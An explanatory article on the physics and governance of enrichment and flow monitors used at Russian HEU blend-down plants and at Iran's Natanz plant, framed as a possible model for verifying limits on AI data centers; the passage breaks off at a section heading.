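# Enrichment and flow monitors that limit what inspectors learn, and their use as a model for AI data centers

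## What inspectors need to know and what the plants keep secret

Enrichment monitors and flow monitors are instruments that inspectors fix to the pipes of a uranium plant to measure the gas inside continuously. The plants hold military or commercial secrets, and their owners accept the instruments because each one yields only a few quantities that both sides agreed on beforehand. In the first of two main cases, the United States installed its Blend Down Monitoring System (BDMS) between 1999 and 2004 at three Russian plants that were diluting uranium from nuclear weapons. In the second, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use, introduced its Online Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) in January 2016 at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. If governments ever agree on limits for AI data centers, they would face a similar problem,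 because the owners would want to keep almost everything about their work private except their compliance.

### Enrichment and blending

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), about 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, but only fast ones can split uranium-238, so power reactors and uranium bombs both depend on the rarer isotope. The percentage of uranium-235 is called the uranium's enrichment, a word also used for the process of raising that percentage. Enriched uranium below 20% is low enriched uranium (LEU), and at 20% or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%.

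These materials are all chemically the same. A pipe full of gas enriched to 4% looks just like one full of gas enriched to 90%, and an ordinary pressure gauge can give the same reading on both.

Enrichment plants process uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6). A gas centrifuge spins it at very high speed. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are a little less than 1% lighter than the rest, so the gas near the axis ends up slightly richer in them. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, plants connect a hundred or more by pipes into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Uranium enters the cascade as feed and leaves as enriched product and depleted tails. Pipes called headers gather the gas from a whole cascade, so they are a natural place for an instrument.

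Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If none of the 7 is lost, a plant must remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67% enrichment, but only about 183 more to reach 90%. The same centrifuges can do this further enrichment if the operator changes the piping or feeds the product through again. The IAEA glossary estimates that a state would need three to twelve months to turn LEU into a finished weapon component, assuming that all the other facilities were ready, and one to three weeks if it started from a pure HEU compound. The agency's planning figure for HEU is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb.

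Dilution runs the other way and is far simpler. At a blending point, HEU gas meets a much larger stream of low-enriched gas, the blendstock, and the mixture leaves through a third pipe as LEU. James Timbie, a State Department official, gives the yearly quantities for the Russian program: as Timbie (2004) reports in *Energy from Bombs*, 30 metric tons of HEU and 885 tons of blendstock at 1.5% made 915 tons of LEU. Counting the uranium-235 on each side gives the enrichment of the product:

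(30 × 0.90 + 885 × 0.015) / 915 = 0.044, or 4.4%.

The same balance works in reverse. If e stands for the enrichment in each pipe, then

HEU flow / blendstock flow = (e of product − e of blendstock) / (e of HEU − e of product),

which here comes to (4.4 − 1.5) / (90 − 4.4), or about 0.034. Three enrichment readings therefore fix the proportions of the mixture. They do not fix the amount, because a trickle and a torrent blended in the same proportions would give identical readings. To know how much HEU had disappeared, an inspector would also need a measurement of flow.

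### What each monitor had to show

The United States and Russia signed the HEU Purchase Agreement on February 18, 1993. The United States agreed to buy LEU made from 500 metric tons of Russian weapons uranium with an average enrichment of at least 90%. Article V also required the two countries to establish "transparency measures" that followed the material from when Russia made it available until it had become LEU. Without these measures, Russia could have made reactor fuel in the ordinary way at its own enrichment plants, sold that, and kept the weapons uranium. Timbie points out that buying such fuel would have had no nonproliferation benefit.

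*Transparency* (Benton, Decman and Leich, 2005) lists three things the American side wanted to establish: that the HEU came from weapons, that the same HEU was then turned into oxide, and that Russia blended the declared quantity into LEU. Instruments on the blending pipes could help only with the third. They had to show that weapons-grade gas was flowing in and coming out diluted, and in what quantity. The program ran for twenty years. Its final shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013 (The Moscow Times, *Final Uranium Fuel From Russia Arrives in U.S.*, 2013), by which time Russia had converted about 20,000 warheads' worth of HEU.

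Visits alone would have left long gaps in monitoring. American monitors could visit two of the three blending plants at most six times a year, for up to five days each time, and had to give 30 working days' notice, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Inspectors needed to know less in Iran. In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It agreed to keep enrichment at or below 3.67% for 15 years, so a monitor on the pipes leaving the cascades only had to show that the gas stayed within that limit. Sampling, the older method, was slow here too. According to the agency's announcement, *New IAEA Uranium Enrichment Monitor to Verify Iran's Commitments under JCPOA* (2016), results could take three weeks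 or longer, mostly because samples had to travel from Iran to laboratories in Austria.

The deal's other limits needed other checks. In *Annex I*, as published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, Iran also accepted a cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67%. Inspectors can count the machines and weigh the gas. (A stockpile of that size holds about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kg in the IAEA's planning figure.)

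### What the hosts had to protect

Inspectors don't need to know how a centrifuge works or what a warhead looks like to answer these questions, but the pipes run through buildings full of such secrets.

Centrifuge design is sensitive for two reasons. Good centrifuges are hard to make, so a leaked design could help another state build a hidden enrichment plant. Commercial operators also compete on design, because centrifuges that use less electricity and break down less often let them charge less. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) advises plant designers to lay out fixed inspection routes and put up visual barriers, and it allows curtains or covers where keeping inspectors out of a room is not enough.

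The layout of the cascades is harder to keep secret. An expert can use the number of stages, and of machines in each, to estimate the performance of a single machine. But inspectors most need to see the piping, because an operator who quietly rearranged it could make HEU. A curtain can't both hide the layout and let inspectors check it, so the IAEA guide recommends routes that hide the machines but leave the relevant pipes in view.

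Operating pressures are also sensitive, though less obviously. A centrifuge works well only within a certain range of gas loads, which depends on its design, so the pressure in the headers gives outsiders a hint about that design. Together with the temperature and the width of the pipe, pressure also gives the mass of gas inside. OLEM has to measure pressure even though it is sensitive. As the IAEA announcement explains, OLEM calculates enrichment from the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, measured by a gamma-ray detector, and the total quantity of uranium gas, determined using pressure and temperature sensors.

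Throughput is the quantity of uranium that passes through the plant in a given time. Anyone who knows the throughput and the enrichment of the feed, product and tails can calculate how much separation the plant performs. Dividing by the number of machines gives the output per machine. A competitor could estimate costs from that, and a foreign government could estimate how quickly the plant might make weapons material. The IAEA learns a good deal of this anyway, since operators must declare the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave. A continuous flow record would add details such as stoppages, slow weeks and machine failures.

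The Russian plants also held weapons secrets. HEU arrived at the first processing sites as metal components from dismantled warheads, and both governments classified the components' shapes. Shape and mass reveal much of a bomb's design, which would help a state trying to build one or an adversary assessing the arsenal. GAO describes an American proposal to shroud the components while Russian workers cut them into chips in front of the monitors.

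The uranium was a gas by the time it reached the blending point, so it no longer had a shape to keep secret, but its isotopes could still reveal some of its history. Uranium-236 does not occur in nature, and Timbie explains that its presence in the HEU meant that the Soviet Union had once fed its enrichment plants with uranium recovered from spent reactor fuel. According to GAO, a 1994 protocol allowed the United States to measure only the concentration of uranium-235 in the material being processed. This kept the monitors from measuring the other isotopes in the undiluted HEU, although the isotopes in the LEU that Russia delivered were analyzed anyway to check it against fuel specifications.

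Commercial data covers production costs, prices, customers and contracts, and such data had recently mattered in a trade dispute between Russia and the United States. In an antidumping case that began in 1991, the US Commerce Department sent questionnaires about production costs to Russia and other former Soviet states. It found the answers deficient and based its calculations largely on information from American industry. In June 1992, Timbie writes, it demanded a deposit or bond of 116% of the value of uranium imports from these countries, which in practice shut Russian uranium out. A plant's internal records would have been useful to either side in such a dispute. Even so, Russia seems to have ranked commercial secrets below military ones. Monitors who reviewed plant documents saw some sensitive commercial information but, according to GAO, no classified national security information.

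Under the JCPOA, the IAEA was to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets in Iran. The same phrase appears in the Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA wider inspection rights in Liechtenstein, a country with no enrichment plant, so it was not a special concession to Iran.

### Narrow meters

A narrow meter is a monitor built, placed or governed so that the inspecting side learns only agreed quantities. The inspecting side is the state or agency that receives the readings, and the host is the state or operator that runs the monitored facility. The limit can come from the physics of the sensor, the instrument's position and data processing, or the rules on what leaves the plant. Real instruments usually combine these.

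The most durable protection for secrets comes from physical limits on what a sensor can measure. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and the portable detectors that American monitors used in Russia counted these rays with sodium iodide crystals, which distinguish energies only coarsely. Benton and colleagues describe how to determine the enrichment from the count rate. Nobody can reconstruct the shape of a warhead part or the design of a rotor from a count rate, regardless of the analyst's skill or what later governments decide. But a sensor usually reveals more than the quantity it is meant to measure. On a gas pipe, the count rises with the density of the gas as well as with its enrichment, so someone who had the raw counts and already knew the enrichment could work out the pressure.

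Careful placement of the instruments and processing of their data can limit that leak. The Americans mounted the BDMS on the outside of three pipes at the blending point, far from the machining of weapon components. At Natanz, OLEM's sensors feed a computer in a sealed cabinet on the site, which performs the calculations, stores the results and transmits encrypted data. If only the enrichment figure leaves such a cabinet, the operating pressure stays secret even though the instrument measured it. The host needs to know that the cabinet transmits nothing extra, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has altered the sensors or the software. To detect tampering, the IAEA uses sealed housings called tamper-indicating enclosures, which show whether anyone has opened them, and coats them with a special paint.

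Rules are the easiest limits to impose and adjust. Even if an instrument records a great deal, the parties can agree to keep the data in the building. The IAEA guide suggests that an inspector could review sensitive process data on site, in the presence of plant staff. In Iran, the parties agreed that the measurements would go to an IAEA workspace at the nuclear site. But the full record still exists, and a rule protects the host only as long as the other side follows it. The rules can also be the last thing the parties settle. In February 1999, the American equipment was already on the pipes at the first Russian plant, but the two governments still disagreed over how the United States could remove and use the equipment's data.

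An enrichment meter on a header pipe in a cascade hall repeatedly measures only the enrichment of the gas, say 3.5%. A camera pointed at the same pipe would record the valves, the neighboring pipework and perhaps the machines behind, but the pictures would look the same whether the gas was at 3.5% or 90%. An inspector free to wander could count the centrifuges, read the pressure gauges and memorize the cascade's layout. The inspector might also notice an extra pipe that drew gas away before it reached the meter. Enrichment readings would not reveal such a pipe, so the IAEA still sends people into cascade halls, along set routes, to look for undeclared withdrawal points and altered piping.

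## Measuring enrichment through the wall of a pipe

Enrichment is a ratio, so a monitor outside the pipe has to find both how much uranium-235 is in the gas and how much uranium there is in total. The BDMS monitor, OLEM and similar monitors all find the uranium-235 by counting its gamma rays. They differ in how they find the total, which determines whether the host has to provide an empty pipe, a few hours of access or a pressure reading.

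### The cobalt beam

Enough of uranium-235's gamma rays, at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), pass through a metal pipe for a detector outside to count them. A fixed share of the nuclei decays every second, so the count rate is proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in front of the detector. But that amount depends on density as well as enrichment, so gas at 8% and a pressure of 20 Torr gives about the same count as gas at 4% and 40 Torr. (A Torr is 1/760 of atmospheric pressure, and the gas in these pipes is usually well below one atmosphere.)

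*The Blend Down Monitoring System Demonstration at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (March-Leuba, Powell and colleagues, 1999) describes how the BDMS Enrichment Monitor resolves this. A small source of radioactive cobalt-57 sends 122 keV gamma rays through the pipe, and the monitor counts how many come out on the far side. The more uranium there is in the pipe, the fewer get through. Both isotopes absorb these rays equally well, because electrons absorb them and every uranium atom has 92 electrons. The cobalt's gamma rays and the uranium's own have different energies, so the monitor can count both at the same time.

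Let E be the enrichment of the gas and ρ its density. If R is the count rate at 186 keV and B is the part of that rate that remains when the pipe is empty, then

R − B = a × E × ρ,

where a is a constant that depends on the detector and the pipe. The beam behaves differently. Each thin layer of gas removes the same fraction of the rays that reach it, so the beam weakens exponentially:

I = I₀ × e^(−bρ), or ln(I₀ / I) = b × ρ.

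Here I₀ is the strength of the beam through the empty pipe, I is its strength through the gas, and b is another constant. Dividing one equation by the other removes the density:

E = K × (R − B) / ln(I₀ / I), with K = b / a.

Engineers find K by running the monitor on gas of known enrichment.

Lombardi (2012), in *From the Lab to the Real World*, tested a similar monitor at Los Alamos National Laboratory on gas at 3.3% enrichment, and her measurements show the cancellation. She used an X-ray tube instead of cobalt, but the arithmetic is the same. The figures below follow from the curves she fitted to her counts, where B is 21.0 counts per second, I₀ is 4,286 and K is 0.0407.

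| | 20 Torr | 40 Torr |
|---|---|---|
| Count rate at 186 keV (R) | 34.0 | 46.9 |
| Net rate (R − B) | 13.0 | 25.9 |
| Beam through the gas (I) | 3,652 | 3,112 |
| ln(I₀ / I) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Enrichment | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Doubling the pressure doubles both the net rate and the logarithm, so the calculated enrichment does not change. The match is exact only because these figures come from smooth curves. In a separate series of runs between 10 and 60 Torr, Lombardi's average readings ranged from 3.28% to 3.33%. Individual readings scattered by about 3% of their value at 10 Torr but only 0.55% at 60 Torr, because gas at lower pressure emits fewer gamma rays to count.

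The weak point of the method is I₀, because the metal stops far more of the beam than the gas does. At the X-ray energy Lombardi normally used, 25.5 keV, an aluminum pipe with 5 mm walls weakens the beam by a factor of about 110, while 10 cm of UF6 at 50 Torr weakens it by a factor of only 1.55. Higher energies pass more easily through both the metal and the gas. At 59.5 keV the pipe weakens the beam by a factor of only 2.1, but the gas absorbs only about 5% of it, which leaves little to measure. Small errors in the beam therefore cause larger errors in the enrichment. In one of Lombardi's tests, a 0.65% drift in the beam shifted the enrichment by 1.6%.

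For the same reason, engineers can't simply calibrate on a spare pipe in a laboratory. A wall nominally 4 mm thick may be anywhere from 3.6 to 4.4 mm. The IAEA's older Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) relied on a laboratory pipe, and Lombardi writes that it could distinguish only LEU of about 4% from HEU above 20%. The BDMS monitor avoids the problem by measuring the actual pipe while it is empty. A blending plant can allow this, but an enrichment plant that runs continuously may not be able to.

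Lombardi found a way to measure the wall with gas still in the pipe. She used two X-ray beams, at 20.0 and 24.35 keV, which UF6 weakens by the same factor. In aluminum, the lower-energy beam loses about 60 times more of its strength. The ratio of the two beams therefore gives the thickness of the wall, whatever the gas pressure. On three test pipes, her results came within 2% of the true thickness, which would still leave an error of 8 to 12% in the enrichment. That is accurate enough to recognize HEU, but not to check compliance with a limit of a few percent.

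### Fluorescence and pressure

The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, which IAEA inspectors used at a plant in Ohio, has the same kind of cobalt source but uses it to make the uranium emit X-rays. A 122-keV gamma ray can knock an electron out of the innermost shell of a uranium atom. When another electron drops into the gap, the atom gives off an X-ray, often at 98.4 keV. This process is called X-ray fluorescence, and more uranium means more X-rays. Close, Johnson and colleagues, in *Operating Procedures for the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor*, give the formula as

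E = K × (R − C) / X,

where C is the count rate from uranium stuck to the pipe and X is the rate of the 98.4-keV X-rays. They divide X by the strength of the source, because cobalt-57 loses half its activity in about nine months and the rate would otherwise sink with it.

This formula has no I₀ in it, so nobody has to measure a beam through an empty pipe, but the method requires more equipment and time. The instrument uses a germanium detector that takes 16 hours to cool. If its compressor stops for more than 30 minutes, inspectors have to let the detector warm up completely and cool it again, which takes 40 hours. A reading takes about 30 minutes on an 8-inch pipe and two hours on a 3-inch pipe. Coiling the stiff cooling lines takes two people. These demands are tolerable for occasional inspections but not for a monitor that has to run unattended for months.

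OLEM has no radioactive source at all. It takes the total from the pressure and temperature of the gas, using the formula that March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, set out:

E = K × (R − B) / ρ.

At low pressure, UF6 behaves almost like an ideal gas, so its density in kilograms per cubic meter is about 5.64 × p / T, where p is the pressure in Torr and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 40 Torr and 27 °C, the density is about 0.75 kg/m³. The detector is a sodium iodide crystal, which needs no cooling.

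| Monitor | Total uranium from | What the plant has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| BDMS Enrichment Monitor | Weakening of a 122-keV beam | An empty pipe for calibration, and permission for a radioactive source |
| Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor | X-rays at 98.4 keV | Repeated access for inspectors, constant power for cooling, and permission for a radioactive source |
| OLEM | Pressure and temperature | A pressure signal, and preferably some changes in pressure |

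Using a cobalt beam instead of a pressure gauge hides no more from inspectors, because the logarithm in the BDMS formula is a measure of the gas's density.

Inspectors have more reason to trust a beam than a pressure signal, because the beam is their own measurement and the pressure signal might come from the operator. OLEM can use either a dedicated IAEA sensor or a device that reads one of the operator's gauges. To make 90% gas at 40 Torr look like 3.67% gas, an operator would have to supply a false pressure signal of about 980 Torr, which is well above atmospheric pressure and which nobody would believe. A signal only 10% too high, which would make 4.0% gas look like 3.64% gas, would be much harder to spot.

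Temperature is another source of error. The sensors sit on the outside of the pipe, so their readings can differ from the temperature of the gas, which a compressor upstream heats and a chilled cylinder downstream can cool. An error of 3 °C changes the calculated enrichment by about 1%. Lombardi considered temperature the hardest part of calibrating a monitor that relies on pressure.

### Uranium on the pipe wall

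UF6 reacts readily with moisture and leaves a thin crust of solid uranium compounds inside the pipe. The uranium-235 in this crust emits the same 186-keV gamma rays as the uranium-235 in the gas. In *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor*, Smith, Jarman and colleagues identify separating the gas's signal from the crust's as the key measurement challenge for OLEM.

The crust barely affects a beam. Lombardi calculated that a deposit half a micrometer thick would change one of her X-ray beams by 0.017%. Nearly all the error is therefore in the uranium-235 count, where it can be large. In the example above, the 21 counts per second came from deposits. If they were not subtracted, the same 3.3% gas would appear to have an enrichment of 8.6% at 20 Torr and 6.0% at 40 Torr. An honest operator would appear to be cheating, and the apparent enrichment would rise whenever the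 pressure fell. Subtracting too much lowers the apparent enrichment and can hide real enrichment.

The most direct remedy is to empty the pipe and measure the count rate at 186 keV. That rate is B, and it comes from the crust or the surrounding room. The BDMS uses this method. The measured value becomes outdated if the crust grows, so someone has to empty the pipe and repeat the measurement from time to time.

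If a plant can't empty the pipe, inspectors may still be able to find B from changes in gas pressure while the plant keeps running. When workers connect a fresh cylinder to collect the product, the pressure in the header drops sharply, but the enrichment of the gas can't change that fast. The count rate plotted against gas density during such a swing therefore forms a straight line. The slope of the line is proportional to the enrichment, and its height at zero density is B.

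March-Leuba, Garner and their coauthors tried this on simulated data for 5% gas, with pressures between 10 and 50 Torr and a background that either jumped or drifted up and down. Three ways of processing the counts recovered average enrichments between 4.98% and 5.01%. But the simulation had large pressure swings, which real plants don't always have. Smith and colleagues built software to simulate difficult cases, including weak pressure changes and sudden shifts in the background.

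If the pressure hardly changes, OLEM's software can use a fixed value for B. Inspectors need to be careful about where that value comes from, because one way to get it is to calculate it from the enrichment the operator declares: B = R − E × ρ / K. The monitor's result will then match the declaration even if the declaration is false, at least on the day of the calibration.

An operator could hide a small difference in enrichment this way but would struggle to hide a large one. Using the laboratory calibration for OLEM and a gas density of 0.75 kilograms per cubic meter, gas at 3.67% should produce about 9 counts per second, and gas at 90% about 229. An operator who declared 3.67% while making 90% would have to explain about 220 extra counts per second as background, in a setup where the real background was about 12. But gas at 4.5% would add only 2 counts per second, which could easily pass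 for a slightly dirtier pipe. Taking an independent sample of the gas at the time of calibration prevents this.

A further option is to use more than one detector, as *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) proposes. One detector receives most of its signal from the gas, and another, with a different view of the pipe, receives most of its signal from the deposits. If G is the amount of uranium-235 in the gas and D the amount on the wall, the two count rates are

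N₁ = g₁G + d₁D and N₂ = g₂G + d₂D.

Calibration supplies the four constants, which leaves two equations and two unknowns:

G = (d₂N₁ − d₁N₂) / (g₁d₂ − g₂d₁).

This method works at constant pressure and with the pipe full. The detectors must have substantially different views, because otherwise the denominator approaches zero and small counting errors cause large errors in the result. The method also assumes that the deposit covers the wall in roughly the same pattern as during calibration. Los Alamos built and calibrated a prototype.

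The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor can do something similar with a single detector. An inspector takes one reading with the slit in front of the detector parallel to the pipe and another with the slit perpendicular to it. The team in Ohio instead measured the deposits separately and subtracted their contribution. The manual reserves the two-slit method for when the deposits grow.

### The trial at Paducah

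From April to July 1998, before any of the equipment went to Russia, American engineers ran the BDMS on a test pipe at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky, where a Russian delegation came to see it. The engineers chose gas enriched to about 1.5% because the plant had it and because it emits few 186-keV gamma rays, which made the test hard. A monitor that works on such gas should easily count the rays from HEU.

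Between June 23 and June 26, the enrichment of the plant's gas fell from about 1.55% to about 1.1%, and the monitor's readings fell with it. March-Leuba and colleagues compared readings from runs of at least two hours with the plant's own values and found that the large majority agreed to within one standard deviation, the usual measure of the random error in a count. This is better evidence than a long agreement at a single enrichment, because a miscalibrated or stuck instrument can match a constant value by luck.

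The engineers also varied the pressure from 1.5 to 4.5 psia (pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum), or roughly 80 to 230 Torr, and switched sections of heating tape on and off along the pipe. Neither affected the enrichment readings. The beam measures the density of the gas directly, so this monitor does not need a temperature measurement.

The operators emptied the pipe of UF6 three times during the trial. The count rate at 186 keV had been 0.47 per second before any gas arrived, and in the three empty periods it averaged 0.49, 0.59 and 0.52, each with an uncertainty of 0.06. March-Leuba and colleagues concluded that no significant deposit had formed. The trial therefore hardly tested the correction for deposits. The pipe was new, and three months of use is short compared with the years the equipment would spend in Russia.

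Conditions at Paducah also differed from those at the Russian plants in pressure and enrichment. The engineers expected pressures of about 0.8 psia in the Russian pipes, lower than they could reach at Paducah, and they had no HEU in the loop. To compensate, they raised the pressure until each meter of pipe held as much uranium-235 as they expected in the Russian blendstock and product pipes. The Russian HEU pipe would hold over ten times more. March-Leuba and colleagues considered the effects of pressure well understood, and the formula supports this view. However, gas at lower pressure weakens the beam less, so any error in I₀ matters more.

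The only notable failure was a typing error in a configuration file, which kept the monitor from saving the measurements it took between May 23 and June 4.

### How accurate OLEM is

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested OLEM in August 2014 on a loop of steel pipe filled with UF6 at five enrichments: 0.71%, 2.97%, 4.62%, 6.0% and 93.7%. The team used the 4.62% gas to find the constant K and the other four to check it. The uncertainty in K was between 1.3% and 2.6%, depending on how the software extracted the count rate from the gamma-ray spectrum.

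March-Leuba and colleagues call the constant consistent across the whole range. Their published count rates allow a closer look. At the highest pressure for each gas, and with four different ways of extracting the count rate, the formula gives these results:

| True enrichment | Calculated enrichment |
|---|---|
| 0.71% | About 0.7% |
| 2.97% | 2.9 to 3.1% |
| 6.0% | 5.5 to 6.0% |
| 93.7% | 94 to 100% |

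So the constant holds from natural uranium to weapons grade, but only to within several percent. Uncertainty in the pressure explains part of the scatter. The team knew the pressure to about 1 Torr, and the 93.7% gas never exceeded 15 Torr, so that uncertainty alone is 7% or more. It can't explain the low values for the 6.0% gas, which was at 57 Torr. For that gas, the method of subtracting the background mattered more. The simplest method gave almost exactly the right value, while two others gave values 7 to 9% low. The team also discarded data it considered unreliable after several mishaps in the laboratory.

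Random counting error is a smaller problem, because it shrinks with counting time. At 4.62% enrichment and 46 Torr, one of the methods yielded about 14 counts per second from the gas and 12 from the background. Ten minutes of counting gives a random error of about 1.5%, and twelve hours reduces it to less than 0.2%. Most of the error left in a long average comes from the pressure, temperature, background and calibration.

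A monitor in a working plant can do better than the laboratory figures suggest if inspectors calibrate it on site. In August 2011 a Los Alamos team installed its Advanced Enrichment Monitor at Capenhurst, Urenco's enrichment plant in England. The version that Lombardi analyzed used the same approach as OLEM, combining a gamma-ray count with a pressure reading from the plant. The team calibrated it once against a sample that the plant had analyzed in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. For about the next six weeks, its twelve-hour averages stayed within 1% of the expected enrichment, which for gas at 4% would be an error of at most 0.04 percentage points.

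The result depends on the sample and on the plant reporting its pressure honestly. Lombardi also had to assume that the true enrichment stayed constant, so some of the apparent error may have been real variation in the product. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012) gives a similar figure, normally better than 1%, but adds that the readings sometimes jumped by about 2%, possibly because of clock errors. A jump of that size would raise a reading of 3.67% to 3.74%. If the plant's limit were 3.67%, inspectors would need a sample to tell whether the operator had exceeded it or the monitor was wrong.

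## Measuring the flow of uranium-235 and tracing it through the blending point

Enrichment readings show the proportions of a blend but not how much material is flowing. The BDMS therefore has a second instrument, the Fissile Mass Flow Monitor, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed. It measures how many grams of uranium-235 pass through each of the three pipes per second, and it checks that gas from the HEU pipe reaches the product pipe.

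The Oak Ridge monitor measures flow by making the gas more radioactive as it passes one point and timing how long that gas takes to reach another. Counting the uranium's own gamma rays can't show whether the gas is moving, because still and moving gas of the same density and enrichment give the same count.

### Marking the gas

*Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) explains how the monitor works. The monitor gets its neutrons from four capsules of californium-252, an artificial isotope. The capsules surround the pipe inside a block of polyethylene, which slows the neutrons until they can split only uranium-235, the isotope that inspectors want to measure.

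A sliding shutter, lined with a lithium compound that absorbs neutrons, switches the neutron beam on and off, usually for ten seconds each. While the shutter is open, neutrons split some of the uranium-235 nuclei in the passing gas into two fragments each. The gas slows the fragments and carries some of them downstream. Many of these fragments are still radioactive, and the gamma rays they give off are called delayed gamma rays because they come some time after the fission.

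Detectors downstream count only gamma rays above 300 keV, which excludes the 186-keV rays that uranium-235 emits as it decays. The fission fragments also emit delayed neutrons, but March-Leuba and colleagues chose gamma rays because each fission yields about 400 times as many.

Gamma emission from the fission fragments falls quickly at first and then slowly. According to the decay model that Uckan and colleagues fitted to their measurements, fragments emit about 0.43 gamma rays per second per fission at the start, 0.09 after six seconds, 0.016 after a minute and 0.001 after ten minutes. The signal is therefore strongest for a detector close to the source, but it lasts long enough to follow HEU past the blending point.

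Many fragments never reach the detector because the gas is so thin that they fly into the pipe wall. At 40 Torr, a common fragment called krypton-90 travels about 9 cm before it stops, nearly the width of a 10 cm pipe. In *Measurement Methodology of the Fissile Mass Flow Monitor*, Uckan, Oberer and colleagues simulated these flights and found that only 27.5% of the fragments stay in the gas under those conditions, about a tenth lower than an earlier estimate. The monitor's software uses this share to convert counts into grams, so an error of a tenth in the share causes an error of about a tenth in the measured flow.

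The uranium crust on the pipe wall, which causes much trouble for enrichment monitors, hardly affects this monitor. Neutrons split uranium in the crust too, but the crust doesn't move, so it produces no delayed pulse downstream. Crust near the detector only adds a steady background.

### From a delay to a flow

If L is the distance from the source to the detector and τ is the delay between the opening of the shutter and the arrival of the marked gas, the gas moves at a velocity of

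v = L / τ.

The height of the pulse gives the concentration m, in grams of uranium-235 per meter of pipe. Multiplying the two gives the mass flow in grams per second:

w = v × m.

In one example from the trial at Paducah, the detector was about 3 m from the source and the pulse arrived after about 6 seconds, so the gas was moving at about 0.5 m/s (March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues, 1998, *Calibration Measurements Using the ORNL Fissile Mass Flow Monitor*).

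They also compared detectors at two distances, about 1 m and 3 m. The marked gas took three times as long to reach the farther one, and the pulse there was much weaker. By the decay model, fragments emit about 40% as many gamma rays after six seconds as after two. The software still calculated nearly the same velocity from both sets of detectors, 0.49 and 0.52 m/s, and the same concentration, 0.35 grams per meter. The resulting flows are 0.17 and 0.18 grams per second. These masses are for whole UF6 molecules containing uranium-235, which weigh about one and a half times as much as the uranium-235 alone.

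This comparison tests the timing and the decay correction well, but it can't reveal an error that affects both detectors equally, such as a wrong value for the strength of the californium source. If the source is stronger or weaker than the value used in the software, the delay is unchanged but the pulse is too high or too low, so the software calculates the wrong concentration.

Californium-252 loses half its strength every 2.65 years. After two years a source has about 59% left, so software that assumed the original strength would report a flow 41% too low. *Implementation of the Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Source Verification and Confirmation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2007) describes how staff checked the replacement sources, which were normally installed every two to three years. Staff first had access to the new capsules at the plant, where they used a camera to read each capsule's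 identification number from 2 to 5 m away and then put the capsule in a polyethylene holder with a neutron counter. Ten seconds of counting gave its strength to within 1.5%, whereas the purchase specification allowed the californium content to differ from its nominal value by up to 8%.

### Fitting the signal

The pulse is small compared with the background. In the Paducah example, the total signal, including background, stayed between 165 and 185 counts. Part of the background is constant radiation from the room. Another part jumps whenever the shutter moves, because neutrons produce additional gamma rays when the polyethylene and the pipe absorb them. If the detector is close to the source, this part can be as much as 25% of the total background. Longer counting doesn't remove it, because it repeats with every cycle, as the pulse does.

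The software can separate the two because the jump in background reaches the detector at once, while the fragments need time to travel. Each minute, the software adds a new block of data to a running average:

new average = (old average × (T − 1) + new data) / T,

where T is a time constant in minutes. It keeps one average with a short time constant and one with a long one. The short one responds faster when the flow changes, and the long one has less random error.

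The software then compares the average with a library of calculated pulse shapes, one for each possible velocity. With a detector 3 m away, gas at 0.4 m/s would produce a pulse after 7.5 seconds, at 0.5 m/s after 6 seconds and at 0.6 m/s after 5 seconds. For each trial velocity, the software adjusts the two backgrounds and the concentration to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the calculated curve and the data. It then picks the velocity with the smallest sum. It ignores data from the fraction of a second when the shutter is moving.

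Pulse shapes also depend on the type of flow. In the HEU pipe, the gas flows slowly in smooth layers, faster in the middle than at the wall, so the marked gas spreads out as it travels. In the two LEU pipes, the flow is turbulent and the marked gas spreads less. Oak Ridge calculated separate libraries for the two cases.

The software also checks whether any uranium-235 is flowing. It repeats the fit with the concentration set to zero and compares the errors. If the fit without uranium-235 is nearly as good, the software reports low confidence that uranium-235 is flowing. When engineers at Paducah closed a valve to test this, the measured flow and the confidence both fell to about zero. Both recovered when the engineers reopened the valve.

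All of this depends on the software having the exact time of each shutter movement, including those on nearby pipes. At Novouralsk, the first Russian plant to receive the equipment, Oak Ridge installed one system on the main blending line and another on a reserve line. Each worked alone, but they failed when both ran at once. *Commissioning Measurements and Experience Obtained from the Installation of a Fissile Mass* (1999) traces the failure to electromagnetic interference, which created a false signal on the cable that synchronized the two sets of shutters. Engineers reproduced the fault at Oak Ridge and corrected it at the plant in June 1999 by modifying the hardware and the software.

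### Counting time and the pipes at Seversk

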